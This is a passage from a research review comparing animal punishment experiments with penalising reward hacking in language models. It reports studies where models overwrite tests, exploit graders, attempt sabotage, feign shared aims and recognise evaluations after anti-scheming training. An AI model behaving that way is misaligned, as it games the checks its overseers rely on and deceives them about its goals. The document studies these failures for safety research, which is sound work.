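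Probes can also detect a behaviour before it appears in the outputs. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), three internal signals related to exploiting the grader became detectable well before the model began to cheat regularly. Removing them later reduced the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, which suggests they helped cause it. But the signals were studied during training that led to reward hacking, so the result does not show how penalties would affect them.

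Penalties also leave detectable traces in a model's answers. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes as DPO without the preferred answer, trains a model only to make certain responses less likely. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found that a classifier could recognise models trained with NPO from their text alone, even on questions unrelated to the material NPO was meant to remove. The classifier may be detecting a general change in how the model writes, so its success does not show that the model has stored the penalised material more strongly.

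Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether penalising a behaviour strengthens its stored form in the network. Such a test would compare a penalised model with a copy for which the developer discarded the flagged answers instead of penalising them. It would use new probes on both models and measure how quickly each relearns the behaviour.

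## How lasting punishment is in animals, and in models

In 1913 the psychologist Edward Thorndike held, in his law of effect, that a satisfying outcome strengthens the connection between a situation and an animal's response to it, and that an annoying outcome weakens that connection. By 1932 he had come to believe that punishment weakened a connection "little or not at all", as Church (1963) reports in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*.

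In B. F. Skinner's 1938 experiment, punishment seemed to have no lasting effect. Skinner stopped giving food to rats that had learned to press a lever for it, a procedure called extinction. For a short time, the lever also slapped the rats' paws when they pressed it. The slaps did not reduce the total number of presses during extinction.

William Estes doubted that the effects of punishment are only temporary. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (1967), he recalls that nearly all of Thorndike's evidence came from very mild punishments, usually just a signal that a response was incorrect, and that Skinner's punishments were also mild. He expected severe punishment to work as reliably as reward. His own experiments, published in 1944, had mixed results but became the main evidence that the effects are temporary.

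### Rats that start pressing again

Estes gave rats electric shocks for pressing the lever at the start of extinction, then measured how long they took to stop pressing it once the shocks had ended. According to Church's summary, the results depended on how severe the shocks were and how long they continued.

| Shocks for pressing | Total presses before stopping | Time before stopping |
|---|---|---|
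| Mild, for 10 minutes | No change | No change |
| Severe, for 10 minutes | Fewer | No change |
| Severe, for 1 hour | Fewer | Shorter |

In another experiment, Estes tracked the recovery from day to day. After initial training, two groups of rats received an hour of food rewards for pressing and a third group received five hours. All three then had 40 minutes without food, during which Estes shocked the third group and one of the others for every press. On the next four days, the rats had an hour a day with neither food nor shocks. The unpunished rats pressed less each day. The punished rats hardly pressed at first, then pressed more. One punished group caught up with the unpunished rats, and the other overtook them.

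The curves crossed, which should not have happened if punishment only sped up extinction. The comparison still does not show that punishment made the rats press more than they would have without it, because the punished group that overtook the unpunished rats was the one with five hours of training, so it also had a stronger habit to recover.

Estes thought that the rats had come to fear the box and the lever, and that this fear interrupted whatever they were doing. To test this, he gave some rats shocks about every 30 seconds, but never during a press or just after one. They pressed about as little as rats shocked for pressing. In another test, after ten minutes of ordinary punishment, he put some rats back in the box for two hours with the lever removed. When the lever returned, these rats recovered much faster than rats that had stayed out of the box, presumably because much of their fear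 had faded.

Later experiments showed that it does matter whether the shock depends on the response. Church describes one by Hunt and Brady, in which rats pressed a lever for food and heard a three-minute signal from time to time. One group received a shock for every press during the signal. The other received two shocks at the end of the signal, whatever the rats did. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal, but the second group crouched and froze, and pressed less even when the signal was off. The first group reached for the lever and pulled back. Its suppression was more specific and ended sooner once the shocks stopped.

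In 1966, Nathan Azrin and William Holz proposed another explanation for Estes's recovery result. In Estes's experiments, shocks came only when food was unavailable, so a rat could treat a shock as a sign that pressing the lever would not produce food. Once the shocks stopped, that sign was gone, and the rat had reason to try the lever again. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) return to this dispute in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. If Azrin and Holz were right, the recovery is evidence less about punishment than about the rats' use of shocks as a signal that food was unavailable.

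### Punishment that lasts

In experiments where the food continued, the effect of punishment depended heavily on its strength. Church cites Karsh, who trained rats to run down an eight-foot alley for food and then gave them one trial a day for 40 days, with both food and a shock at the end. Shocks of 75 volts had no clear effect. At 150 volts the rats slowed down but kept running, and at 300 and 600 volts they stopped completely within a few trials. Azrin found the same pattern in pigeons pecking a key. They ignored very weak shocks, pecked less with moderate ones and stopped with very strong ones.

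When punishment reduces a behaviour without suppressing it completely, the same animals can provide evidence for either side of the dispute. When Azrin punished pigeons with a moderate shock for every peck, they pecked less at first but returned to their old rate after several sessions, even though the shocks continued. When he then stopped the shocks, the pigeons sometimes pecked faster for a while than they would have without any punishment. Church calls this a contrast effect and points out that in other cases some suppression remains after the punishment ends.

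Several other conditions affect how well punishment works:

- **Delay.** Kamin trained rats to cross a box to avoid a shock, then shocked them for crossing. The longer the delay between crossing and shock, up to 40 seconds, the more often the rats crossed before they gave up. Even a 40-second delay reduced crossing compared with no punishment.
- **Consistency.** A shock strong enough to suppress pecking when it usually follows a peck may have no effect when it follows only occasionally.
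- **Earlier exposure.** Miller's rats were much less affected by a 335-volt shock if he had gradually raised the voltage during training. Gradual exposure in a different apparatus gave no such protection.
- **The reward.** In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats working for sugar cut back much more under punishment than rats working for cocaine.

Under the right conditions, punishment can suppress a behaviour for days or months. Lichtenstein shocked ten dogs on the foreleg as they ate. They stopped eating in the apparatus after an average of 1.7 shocks, and did not eat there again in 60 trials over the next three days. Three other dogs were shocked when the food appeared, before they began to eat, and they went on eating. In a similar experiment by Masserman, most of the cats refused to eat in the apparatus for months, although they were very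 hungry.

Solomon (1964) concludes in *Punishment* that it is an oversimplification to call the effects of punishment either temporary or permanent in general. He also finds it surprising that eating is so easy to suppress. Although animals need to eat to survive, eating was not the behaviour most likely to return after punishment.

### Giving the animal something else to do

Many of the experiments that found only temporary suppression gave the animal no other way to get food. A hungry rat could either risk a shock or go without, and the risk became more worthwhile as it grew hungrier. Solomon thinks this explains much of why the punished behaviour returned.

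Solomon contrasts these experiments with one by Whiting and Mowrer. They rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped using that route, the experimenters opened a new one that also led to food. The rats never took the old route again. He says that even a very weak punishment can have a long-lasting effect when there is a new way to reach the old goal.

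The alternative may not need to be available all the time. Solomon describes preliminary observations of puppies that his laboratory punished with a rolled-up newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. The puppies would starve when only horsemeat was available, but ate eagerly when the pellets returned.

Punishment can also speed up learning when a correct choice is available. Muenzinger trained rats to choose between a black card and a white card, with food behind one of them. Rats that received a weak shock for each wrong choice made an average of 10.8 errors in 100 trials, while rats that received no shocks made 30.0. The rats could get all the food they wanted by choosing the other card, so the punishment did not have to suppress a habit on its own.

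This evidence fits the suppression view's claim that replacing a behaviour matters more than penalising it. It does not show that the old habit has gone, because a rat that always takes the new route gives no sign of how readily it would take the old one if the new route closed.

### Renewal in a different place

Even complete suppression may hold only in the place where the animal learned it. In *Renewal after the punishment of free operant behavior*, Bouton and Schepers (2014) trained rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then punished pressing with shocks in a second chamber that looked and smelled different. The rats stopped pressing completely in the second chamber but pressed strongly again when they returned to the first. This return after a change of surroundings is called renewal. In a further experiment, pressing also returned in a third chamber, where the rats had neither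 learned to press nor received shocks for it.

The rats had learned not to make a particular response in a particular chamber. Bouton and Schepers ruled out a simple fear of the second chamber by training two responses, one in each chamber, and punishing each in the other. Both chambers then had the same history of shocks, yet each response returned only in the chamber where the rats had first learned it.

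Extinction without punishment is also tied to its surroundings. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes it as context-dependent inhibition that leaves the original learning in place. Researchers later compared extinction and punishment directly in rats that had learned to press for food in one chamber. The rats then spent four daily sessions in another chamber, where pressing brought nothing for one group and brought food with occasional shocks for the other. Punishment suppressed pressing more by the end, but pressing increased by similar amounts in both groups in the original chamber. In a second experiment, which used a single chamber, pressing also recovered to a similar degree in both groups after about a week's rest.

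A third experiment is the closest animal equivalent of retraining a penalised model. After four sessions of punishment or extinction, the researchers rewarded pressing again, without shocks. The rats that had gone through extinction returned to pressing much faster than they had first learned it. The punished rats took about as long as they had the first time.

The punished rats relearned the response more slowly than rats that had only stopped getting food, whereas they should have relearned it faster if punishment made a response more available. This does not mean that punishment had erased the response, since after similar punishment it could return at once in the original chamber. The researchers proposed that the punished rats had learned to hold back while food was available, so the return of food changed little for them, but that it put the other rats back in the context where pressing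 had produced food.

*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that renewal also occurs with drugs. Rats that stop taking alcohol or cocaine in one chamber because doing so brings shocks try to get it again in the chamber where they first took it. Shocks delivered at random, regardless of what the rat does, do not reduce alcohol-taking. Marchant and colleagues conclude that in these experiments the rats mainly learn what their own action causes. Fear of the surroundings matters early on and then fades, which may be why Estes, who gave only brief periods of punishment, found that shocks unrelated to the rats' behaviour worked as well.

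Relapse after punishment and relapse after extinction depend partly on different processes in the brain. When researchers temporarily switched off part of the amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats and rewards, rats sought cocaine less in the original chamber after extinction but more after punishment. Switching off the lateral hypothalamus reduced relapse to alcohol after either procedure. Renewal after both procedures therefore does not show that punishment and extinction suppress a behaviour in the same way.

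### When punishment keeps a behaviour going

The best evidence that punishment can strengthen a behaviour comes from animals that had learned the behaviour to escape or avoid pain. Gwinn trained rats to escape shocks by running around a circular alley, then shocked them only if they ran. These rats kept running for more trials than rats that received no shocks, and stronger shocks kept them running longer, though they eventually stopped. Psychologists call this persistence self-punitive behaviour, or a vicious circle.

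One explanation is that a shock restores the fear that first made the rat run. Carlsmith tested a similar idea in experiments that Solomon describes. He trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished running with either the same stimulus or the other one. The rats kept running longer when the punishment matched what they had learned to avoid than when it was different but equally unpleasant. If any unpleasant event drew the rats back to the punished act, the change of stimulus should not have mattered so much.

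Even a warning can have this effect. Riess trained seven rats to postpone shocks by responding and, on alternate days, paired a light with shock. The rats responded faster when a response briefly turned on the light, although the light gave them no benefit. The effect faded quickly once the light no longer came before a shock, and returned when Riess paired them again. Church lists two studies that failed to reproduce the original running effect, one of which gave the rats only ten escape trials before punishing them.

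In a more extreme case from the 1960s, researchers trained squirrel monkeys to press a lever to postpone shocks, then changed the schedule so that presses produced shocks at intervals. Some monkeys kept pressing even when the lever did nothing but produce shocks. They too had learned to press because of shocks, so their behaviour is not evidence that punishment would sustain a response learned for food.

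Estes revised his theory of punishment partly because of such results. He now supposed that fear reduces motivation for behaviour driven by hunger but adds to it for behaviour driven by fear. The same shock should then suppress pressing for food and sometimes increase running from shock. He admitted that his theory could not yet predict exactly when the increase would occur.

Punishment can also increase a behaviour if it has come to signal a reward. Holz and Azrin gave pigeons some sessions in which pecking brought both food and shocks, and others in which it brought neither. Later, when there was no food, the pigeons pecked far faster if their pecks produced shocks. The shock had been a reliable sign that food was available. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (2018) points out that a shock can become such a signal by accident. A rat that presses a lever feels the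 shock at once but has to walk to the food, so the shock regularly comes before the reward and may become less unpleasant as a result.

Whether a shock comes before or during eating can reverse its effect, and Solomon says one cannot imagine a more dramatic difference. A cat shocked while eating may refuse food for a long time, but a cat for which a shock signals food may start to eat within five seconds of the shock.

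In Muenzinger's experiment with the cards, rats that received a shock for choosing the correct card, and then got the food, also learned faster than rats that received no shocks. He thought the shocks made the rats pause before choosing, so they saw the cards for longer. A forced delay at the point of choice also sped up learning. When he repeated the experiment, shocks for wrong choices worked better than shocks for right ones. Wischner and colleagues later found that shocks for correct choices slowed learning at every strength they tried. Church concludes that when such shocks do help, they probably help despite being paired with the correct choice.

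### Learning which action is punished

An animal can also keep doing something that is punished because it has not worked out what causes the punishment. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*. They trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. One lever then also began to produce a warning signal and a shock. A rat could avoid the shocks and keep most of its food by using the other lever.

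On average the rats moved to the safe lever, but they fell into two groups. Fifteen largely gave up the punished lever and kept pressing the safe one. The other 33 cut back a little on both. The obvious explanations for the 33 were that they might have minded the shock less, wanted the food more, or failed to connect the shock with the lever.

The first two explanations did not fit. Both groups pressed much less during the warning signal, so the insensitive rats had learned to fear it about as well as the others. Both groups also pressed for food at similar rates before the shocks began, and how often a rat pressed then did not predict how much it would later avoid the punished lever. Because the insensitive rats had not cut back enough, they received larger increases in shock strength as training went on, but they still did not learn to treat the levers differently. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel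 and colleagues conclude that these rats were afraid but could not use their fear to change the right behaviour. The data do not show whether the rats failed to notice the connection between the punished lever and the shocks, or noticed it and failed to act on it.

Researchers can separate these two failures in people, because people can be told about the connection. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) developed a computer game to do this, described in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*. Players click on planets to earn points, but clicking on one planet can also bring pirates who take points away. As with the rats, players who kept choosing the punished action had often not learned what it caused.

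*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* pooled three further experiments, with 404 people. In the first part, nobody told the participants which action led to the losses.

| Group | People | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 104 | Avoided the punished action | Avoided it |
| Unaware | 191 | Kept choosing it | Avoided it |
| Compulsive | 109 | Kept choosing it | Kept choosing it |

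All three groups clicked at similar rates before the punishment began, about 47 times a minute. The unaware and compulsive players kept up both actions while the sensitive players concentrated on one, so lower effort does not explain the difference. Almost two-thirds of the people who did not learn from punishment alone changed their behaviour once they knew what caused the punishment. The unaware group's persistence was therefore poor evidence that punishment had made the action attractive. Information did not help the compulsive group, so their persistence needs another explanation.

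### Which parts of the parallel hold for models

Many of the conditions that affect how punishment works in rats have no counterpart in reinforcement learning. A penalty that arrives an hour late works as well as an immediate one, because the training program records which answer received which score. A larger penalty doesn't always have a stronger effect, and raising the deduction from 3 to 30 can leave GRPO's update unchanged, as in the coding example. Since a model feels no fear, a penalty cannot restore the fear that would drive a self-punitive habit.

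Contingency does have a counterpart. Suppose a detector flags a fraction $h$ of the answers that overwrite the tests and, by mistake, a fraction $f$ of the honest ones. If each flag costs $c$, the average penalty on overwriting exceeds the average penalty on honesty by

$$c\,(h-f)$$

With $h$ at 90 per cent and $f$ at 10 per cent, four-fifths of the penalty works against overwriting. If the detector flags half of the runs that overwrite tests and half of those that do not, none of the penalty works against overwriting, however large $c$ is. A rat likewise learns nothing about pressing a lever from shocks that come as often without a press as with one. Unlike the rat, the training algorithm does not have to notice the connection between the behaviour and the penalty, but the detector still has to provide one. If a model keeps overwriting tests under a poor detector, this is not evidence that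 the penalties have drawn its attention to overwriting.

The recovery of Azrin's pigeons suggests another comparison. If the developer switches the detector off but continues training, and overwriting earns a higher reward than honest work, overwriting will come back whether or not it was penalised earlier. The comparison would test whether earlier penalties make it come back faster.

In the simplest case, with two possible answers whose logits move independently and updates averaged over many samples, it comes back more slowly. If $p$ is the probability of overwriting and $\Delta r$ its advantage in reward over honest work, the gap between the two logits grows at each step by

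$$2\eta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta r$$

The growth depends only on the current value of $p$, so a model that starts lower follows the same path later. If penalties have reduced overwriting from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it takes about eight times as long to reach 50 per cent as it would have from 10 per cent. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it takes nearly four times as long. The penalised model never overtakes an unpenalised copy, so it shows nothing like the pigeons' burst of extra pecking. A real network has many more weights, on which penalties could have other lasting effects, and any rebound would have to come from those effects.

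Renewal is the animal result with the clearest parallel in language models. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic and Redwood Research studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its grader. The blogger thezvi reprints the abstract in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

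The researchers then gave the model safety training based on human feedback, using ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out work with software tools. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

The order of events matches that in Bouton and Schepers's experiment. The model learned to misbehave in one setting, was trained not to in another, and misbehaved again in a setting like the first. But the rats pressed a lever in the second chamber and were shocked for it, whereas a model answering chat questions has little opportunity to sabotage a codebase, so the safety training may never have penalised sabotage. The training also rewarded good answers, so its limits can't be attributed to penalties alone. The abstract reports that misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, not that the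 safety training increased it.

The training data can also create apparent differences in how long a correction lasts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad behaviour. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the researchers equalised the lengths and preserved the content, they could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The fine-tuning used no explicit penalties, so these reversals do not show what a penalty does. But response length could similarly distort a test of whether penalised behaviour returns.

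A model may also learn to recognise when someone is testing it. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing aims their developers do not share. In their tests, the models took covert actions much less often after the training, but mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on that recognition, and may not carry over to situations that do not look like tests. Penalising a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less legible, which makes it harder to tell why the model behaved well.

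## Whether punishment draws attention in animals and people

Karl Muenzinger found in 1934 that shocking rats for choosing the correct card helped them learn which card was correct. He thought the shocks made the rats pause and take in more of the cards. If he was right, punishment can draw attention, but in this case to what the rats saw before they acted, and not necessarily to the act itself.

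### What the shocked rats attended to

Muenzinger and his colleagues tested the explanation in further experiments, which Church reviews. Rats that got a shock just after every choice, right or wrong, learned faster than rats that got one just before every choice. The shock before the choice was no better than no shock. A gap in the maze just past the choice point also sped up learning, while a gap before it did not. A rat cannot learn which card is correct from the gap or from a shock given for every choice, so hesitation in front of the cards is a plausible reason for the improvement.

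The shocks also deterred the rats. In a 1947 experiment by Wischner, rats that were shocked for right choices at first chose correctly less often than chance, but they learned quickly once they started to enter the alley with the shock. Muenzinger's group reported in 1952 that shocks for right choices helped rats already used to being shocked, but made little difference to other rats. Whatever helped the rats learn seems to have competed with their ordinary avoidance of shocks.

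Fowler and Wischner, at the University of Pittsburgh, later offered a different explanation of why a shock for a correct choice can help learning. They proposed that when the two arms of a maze look alike, a rat that has found food in one arm also expects some in the other, which slows its learning. A shock in the correct arm speeds up learning by giving the rat another cue to tell the arms apart, but it also slows learning because the rat tries to avoid it. The cue should matter most when the arms are hard to tell apart and the shock is weak.

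*The effects of punishment intensity and stimulus characteristics on discriminative escape conditioning* (Clark, 1971) summarises evidence that fits this prediction. When rats had to tell black from white, which is easy for them, stronger shocks for correct choices led to more errors. When they had to tell bright from dim, weak shocks for correct choices sped up learning and strong ones slowed it.

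Two further tests separated the effect of the cue from the effect of the pain. Fowler, Fago and colleagues (1973) report in *Signaling and affective functions in Pavlovian conditioning* that the sedative amobarbital, which makes shocks less unpleasant, removed the harmful effect of stronger shocks, and rats on the drug learned better as the shocks got stronger. The other test replaced shocks with bursts of white noise, some too weak to be unpleasant. The noise improved learning by about the same amount whether it followed right or wrong choices, so it cannot have worked by making the rats avoid one of them.

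In the 1973 experiment, researchers first trained 96 rats with a brief, quiet sound. For some rats the sound came before a shock, for some it signalled that no shock was coming, and for others it had no connection with shocks. The rats then learned to find food in the brighter of two goal boxes, and most of them heard their sound whenever they chose correctly. Rats whose sound predicted shock made the fewest errors, while those whose sound predicted safety made the most, even though relief should have been a small reward. The unconnected sound made little difference.

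Other experiments had the opposite outcome when the sounds followed wrong choices. A cue that only made the arms easier to tell apart should have helped whether it followed right or wrong choices, as the white noise did. Fowler and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned to expect something after the sound, as well as to fear it. The rats may have transferred part of this general expectation to the food.

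In a later experiment, *Facilitating stimulus effects of reward and punishment in discrimination learning* (Fowler, Hochhauser and Wischner, 1981) used a lit box and a dark one, which rats can easily tell apart, and made the task harder by varying the food. For some of the 64 rats, the two boxes held similar amounts, such as three pellets and one. For others, the amounts differed more, such as five and one. Half the rats also got a mild shock in the correct box. The shock reduced errors overall. In separate tests, it reliably helped when the rewards were similar and did not help when they differed more, but the direct test of whether its benefit depended on the rewards was not significant.

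The rats ran more slowly down the arms if they had been getting shocks, which suggests they disliked being shocked. But the shocks had no significant effect on how long the rats took to choose an arm, at least over the first 25 trials. That counts against Muenzinger's pause as the explanation here, though the pause might still explain his own results.

In all these experiments the rats went to the shocked side because the food was there. The shock helped them learn where the food was, but there is no sign that it made the shocked choice attractive. Clark's own experiments used no food. His rats escaped a shock by choosing one of two visual patterns and were punished for choosing the other. They did better when the distinctive feature was on the punished pattern, and Clark concluded that they had learned mainly from that pattern, so they attended to it even though they chose it less often.

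### Two theories of which cues gain attention

Later theories of learning give each cue its own level of attention, which changes with experience. Suppose a light comes before a shock. Let $V$ be how strongly the animal expects the shock when it sees the light, and let $\lambda$ be 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\alpha$ be the animal's attention to the light, meaning how readily it learns about the light.

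Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that attention grows to the best available predictor. For a cue $A$, with $\theta$ as a learning rate,

$$\Delta V_A = \theta\,\alpha_A\,(\lambda - V_A)$$

and $\alpha_A$ rises when the cue predicts the outcome better than everything else present, which he labelled $X$:

$$|\lambda - V_A| < |\lambda - V_X|$$

Otherwise $\alpha_A$ falls. Suppose a tone sounds along with the light, and the animal's expectation of shock is 0.6 from the light and 0.3 from the tone. When the shock comes, the error is 0.4 for the light and 0.7 for the tone, so attention to the light rises and attention to the tone falls. If attention to the light rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the next error of the same size will change the animal's expectation from the light 1.5 times as much. The rule also applies to a cue that reliably predicts safety.

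John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall argued nearly the opposite in 1980. An animal gains little by studying a cue it already understands, so they made attention depend on how surprising the outcome was the last time the cue appeared:

$$\alpha_n = |\lambda_{n-1} - V_{n-1}|, \qquad \Delta V_n = S\,\alpha_n\,\lambda_n$$

Here $n$ counts the trials, $S$ reflects how noticeable the cue is, and $V$ is the total expectation from all the cues present. If the animal's expectation of a shock is 0.2 and a shock comes, its attention on the next trial is 0.8. Once its expectation reaches 0.95, another shock leaves attention at 0.05. If shocks follow the light half the time and the expectation settles at 0.5, the error is 0.5 whether or not a shock comes, so attention stays at 0.5.

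Under Pearce and Hall's theory, certain punishment should hold attention only while it is new, but occasional punishment should hold it indefinitely. Under Mackintosh's theory, attention to a reliable sign of punishment should last. Neither theory has a term for the urge to perform the punished act. If anything, a higher $V$ gives the animal more reason not to perform it.

### Colours that predicted a shock

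Koenig, Uengoer and Lachnit (2017), in *Attentional Bias for Uncertain Cues of Shock in Human Fear Conditioning*, tested these predictions on 32 students. Each student saw three colours 18 times each. A shock always followed one colour, followed another half the time, and never followed the third. The researchers then told the students that there would be no more shocks and gave them 240 trials of a new task, in which they had to look as quickly as possible at a diamond among circles. In three-quarters of the trials, one circle had one of the three colours, which the students could ignore.

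An eye tracker recorded how often participants looked at the coloured circle first, and how long they looked at it before moving to the diamond. The table compares the results with the order each theory predicts.

| | Never shocked | Shocked half the time | Always shocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention predicted by Mackintosh | High | Low | High |
| Attention predicted by Pearce and Hall | Low | High | Low |
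| How often the colour drew the first look | Least | In between | Most |
| How long it held the eyes | Shortest | Longest | In between |

First looks at a colour became more common as the chance of a shock rose. This fits neither theory, but it is what would happen if attention depended on how strongly a person expected a shock. Uncertainty seemed to matter only after the eyes had landed on the colour. Even then, the difference between colours followed by a shock half the time and those always followed by one was not reliable, so the experiment gives only weak support for an extra bias towards uncertain signals. Koenig and colleagues think that expectation and uncertainty together determine how long people look at a colour. They cite an earlier experiment with loud noise in which people looked longer at uncertain signals than at reliable ones. But participants in that experiment had to predict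 the outcome each time, so they may just have taken longer to decide.

The bias was also modest. The colours, including the one that was never followed by a shock, drew the first look in about 25 per cent of trials at the start of the search task and about 15 per cent at the end. Much of the capture must have come from one coloured circle standing out among grey ones.

However, it is fairly well established that shocks add to a colour's natural prominence. Theeuwes (2018), in *Visual Selection*, reviews several experiments in which a stimulus that had preceded shocks drew attention, and sometimes eye movements, more than an equally noticeable one that had not. In one experiment, the participants did not know which stimulus predicted the shock. He groups this effect with others of past experience that operate quickly and without effort, whatever the person is trying to do.

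### Colours that cost money

The results are different for losses of money. In *Appetitive and aversive outcome associations modulate exogenous cueing* (Bucker and Theeuwes, 2016), people watched two boxes on a screen. The outline of one box flashed in a colour, and then a line appeared in one of the boxes, regardless of where the flash had been. Participants reported whether the line was horizontal or vertical. One colour always earned them 10 cents and another always lost them 5 cents, regardless of their response, while a third had no effect on their money.

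People respond faster to a line in the flashed box if their attention is still there. The table gives this advantage in milliseconds for lines that appeared 20 or 810 milliseconds after the flash. A negative number means people were slower at the flashed box. The second experiment used different participants and had no gains.

| Colour of the flash | First experiment, at once | First experiment, delayed | Second experiment, at once | Second experiment, delayed |
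|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 23 | 8 | – | – |
| No money | 17 | −3 | 16 | 5 |
| Loss | 10 | −9 | 14 | −10 |

A flash in the loss colour drew attention at first, as a sudden flash of any colour does, but within a second people's attention had moved away from it. Only the second experiment gave evidence that this change over time was specific to losses, since the corresponding test in the first was not significant. The loss colour did not attract more attention than the neutral one in either experiment, even at the start.

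Earlier studies had found that colours linked to losses attract attention as strongly as colours linked to gains. In *Value-based attention capture*, Becker, Hemsteger and colleagues (2020) point out that these studies were flawed because participants could avoid or reduce a loss by responding quickly and correctly to the colour. Attending to the colour therefore helped them, which psychologists call negative reinforcement rather than punishment.

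Becker and colleagues removed this incentive. In the training stage, participants looked for a red, green or yellow circle among circles of other colours and reported the direction of a line inside it. For one of the three colours, a correct response earned 10 cents 80 per cent of the time and lost 10 cents otherwise. For a second colour, the punished one, these proportions were reversed, and for the third, no money was won or lost. Wrong or late responses never earned or lost money, so participants could avoid losses by not responding to the punished colour.

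In the test stage, the participants looked for the odd shape out, and colour no longer mattered. If one of the colours from the earlier stage drew their attention, they should have taken longer to find the shape or made more mistakes. The table gives the results for the 46 people analysed in the first experiment and the 42 in the second.

| Distracting colour | First experiment, response time | First experiment, correct | Second experiment, response time |
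|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 664 ms | 77.3% | 681 ms |
| Former target, no money | 690 ms | 76.9% | 679 ms |
| Former target, mostly losses | 678 ms | 77.0% | 680 ms |
| Former target, mostly gains | 707 ms | 73.3% | 696 ms |

The rewarded colour was the most distracting in both experiments. The punished colour distracted people no more than the colour that had been a target with no money at stake. In the first experiment, these two colours were more distracting than colours that had never been targets, so comparing the punished colour only with those would have made it look as if losses draw attention.

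In the first experiment, participants gave fewer correct responses to the punished colour than to the others across training, so they had fewer chances to learn about it. The researchers corrected for this in the second experiment by adjusting the number of trials until everyone had given almost the same number of correct responses to each colour. The punished colour still had no special effect. The data were about eight times as likely if the punished and neutral colours were equally distracting as if they differed.

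*Punishment-related memory-guided attention* (Suárez-Suárez, Rodríguez Holguín and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 27 participants learned where a small key was hidden in each of 192 photographs. In a final round, half of the photographs carried a penalty of 25 cents for each key the participants failed to find. The next day, they spotted keys faster in those photographs than in the others. Finding the key had saved them money, so this is another case in which attention was beneficial.

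It is still uncertain why a shock draws attention when a lost coin does not. Becker and colleagues suggest that losing 10 cents may be too mild a punishment. They prefer the explanation that attention to rewarded colours depends on dopamine release, which losses reduce, while attention to signs of shock depends on a separate fear system centred on the amygdala.

### Losses that sharpen attention to the whole task

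Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman proposed in 2013 that the possibility of losing makes people attend more to the whole task, including its gains, an effect they call loss attention. A loss could then improve someone's choices without drawing attention to any particular colour or action, and Becker's test would not detect this broader effect.

A softmax choice between two options can illustrate the idea. If the better option is worth $d$ more than the other, and $s$ is how sensitive the person is to the difference, the chance of choosing the better option is

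$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s d}}$$

With $d = 1$ and a sensitivity of 0.5, the person chooses the better option 62 per cent of the time. If a small loss lowers the value of the better option by 0.1 but also doubles the person's sensitivity, $d$ falls to 0.9, yet the person chooses the better option 71 per cent of the time. If the loss falls on the worse option instead, $d$ rises to 1.1 and the figure is 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Muenzinger found the same order when he repeated his experiment. Rats learned best with shocks for wrong choices, less well with shocks for right ones, and worst with no shocks.

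This is the closest that research on attention comes to the worry that punishment encourages what it punishes. In the example, the loss makes a person choose the punished option more often, but only because that option is still the better one after the loss and the person now sees this more clearly. If the loss were 1.5, the option would be the worse one, and closer attention would make the person choose it less. A small fine for a profitable trick might therefore make people more aware that the trick is profitable, but a fine that made it unprofitable would not.

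### Noticing the signal and wanting to act

Most of the evidence for stronger attention comes from experiments in which a cue signals something unpleasant, rather than ones in which a person's action causes it. In Koenig and colleagues' experiment, a shock followed the colour whatever the students did, so they were learning to look at a warning and were not being punished for any behaviour. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, responding to the colour caused the loss, which makes it a better model of punishment, and the punished colour gained no extra attention. By the end of training in their first experiment, participants also failed to respond in time to the punished colour more often than to the neutral one. Becker and colleagues see this as a weak sign that people were learning to suppress attention to the colour, though they may just have been less willing to respond.

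An animal can also attend to a warning and still be willing to act. In experiments by Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, rats that kept pressing a punished lever had learned to fear the warning signal about as well as rats that stopped pressing it. If attention to the warning determined how much they pressed, the two groups should have pressed about equally.

Attention might still lead to action when the thing that draws it was once rewarding. Becker and colleagues mention a theory that drug-related cues catch an addict's attention, strengthen craving and so contribute to relapse. A punished behaviour has usually earned rewards too, or there would have been little reason to punish it. If it still draws attention after punishment, the earlier rewards may be responsible. Separating the effects of punishment and earlier reward would require comparing a behaviour that was rewarded and then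 punished with one that was rewarded equally and then left unrewarded. Attention experiments with colours avoid the problem by giving the punished colour little or no history of reward, which may be why they find so little attraction to it.

### What carries over to a model that does not perceive its penalty

The coding model can become more sensitive to features that predict a penalty, because of the way the training updates add up. It never sees its score, so it cannot notice a penalty, be startled by it or pause in response.

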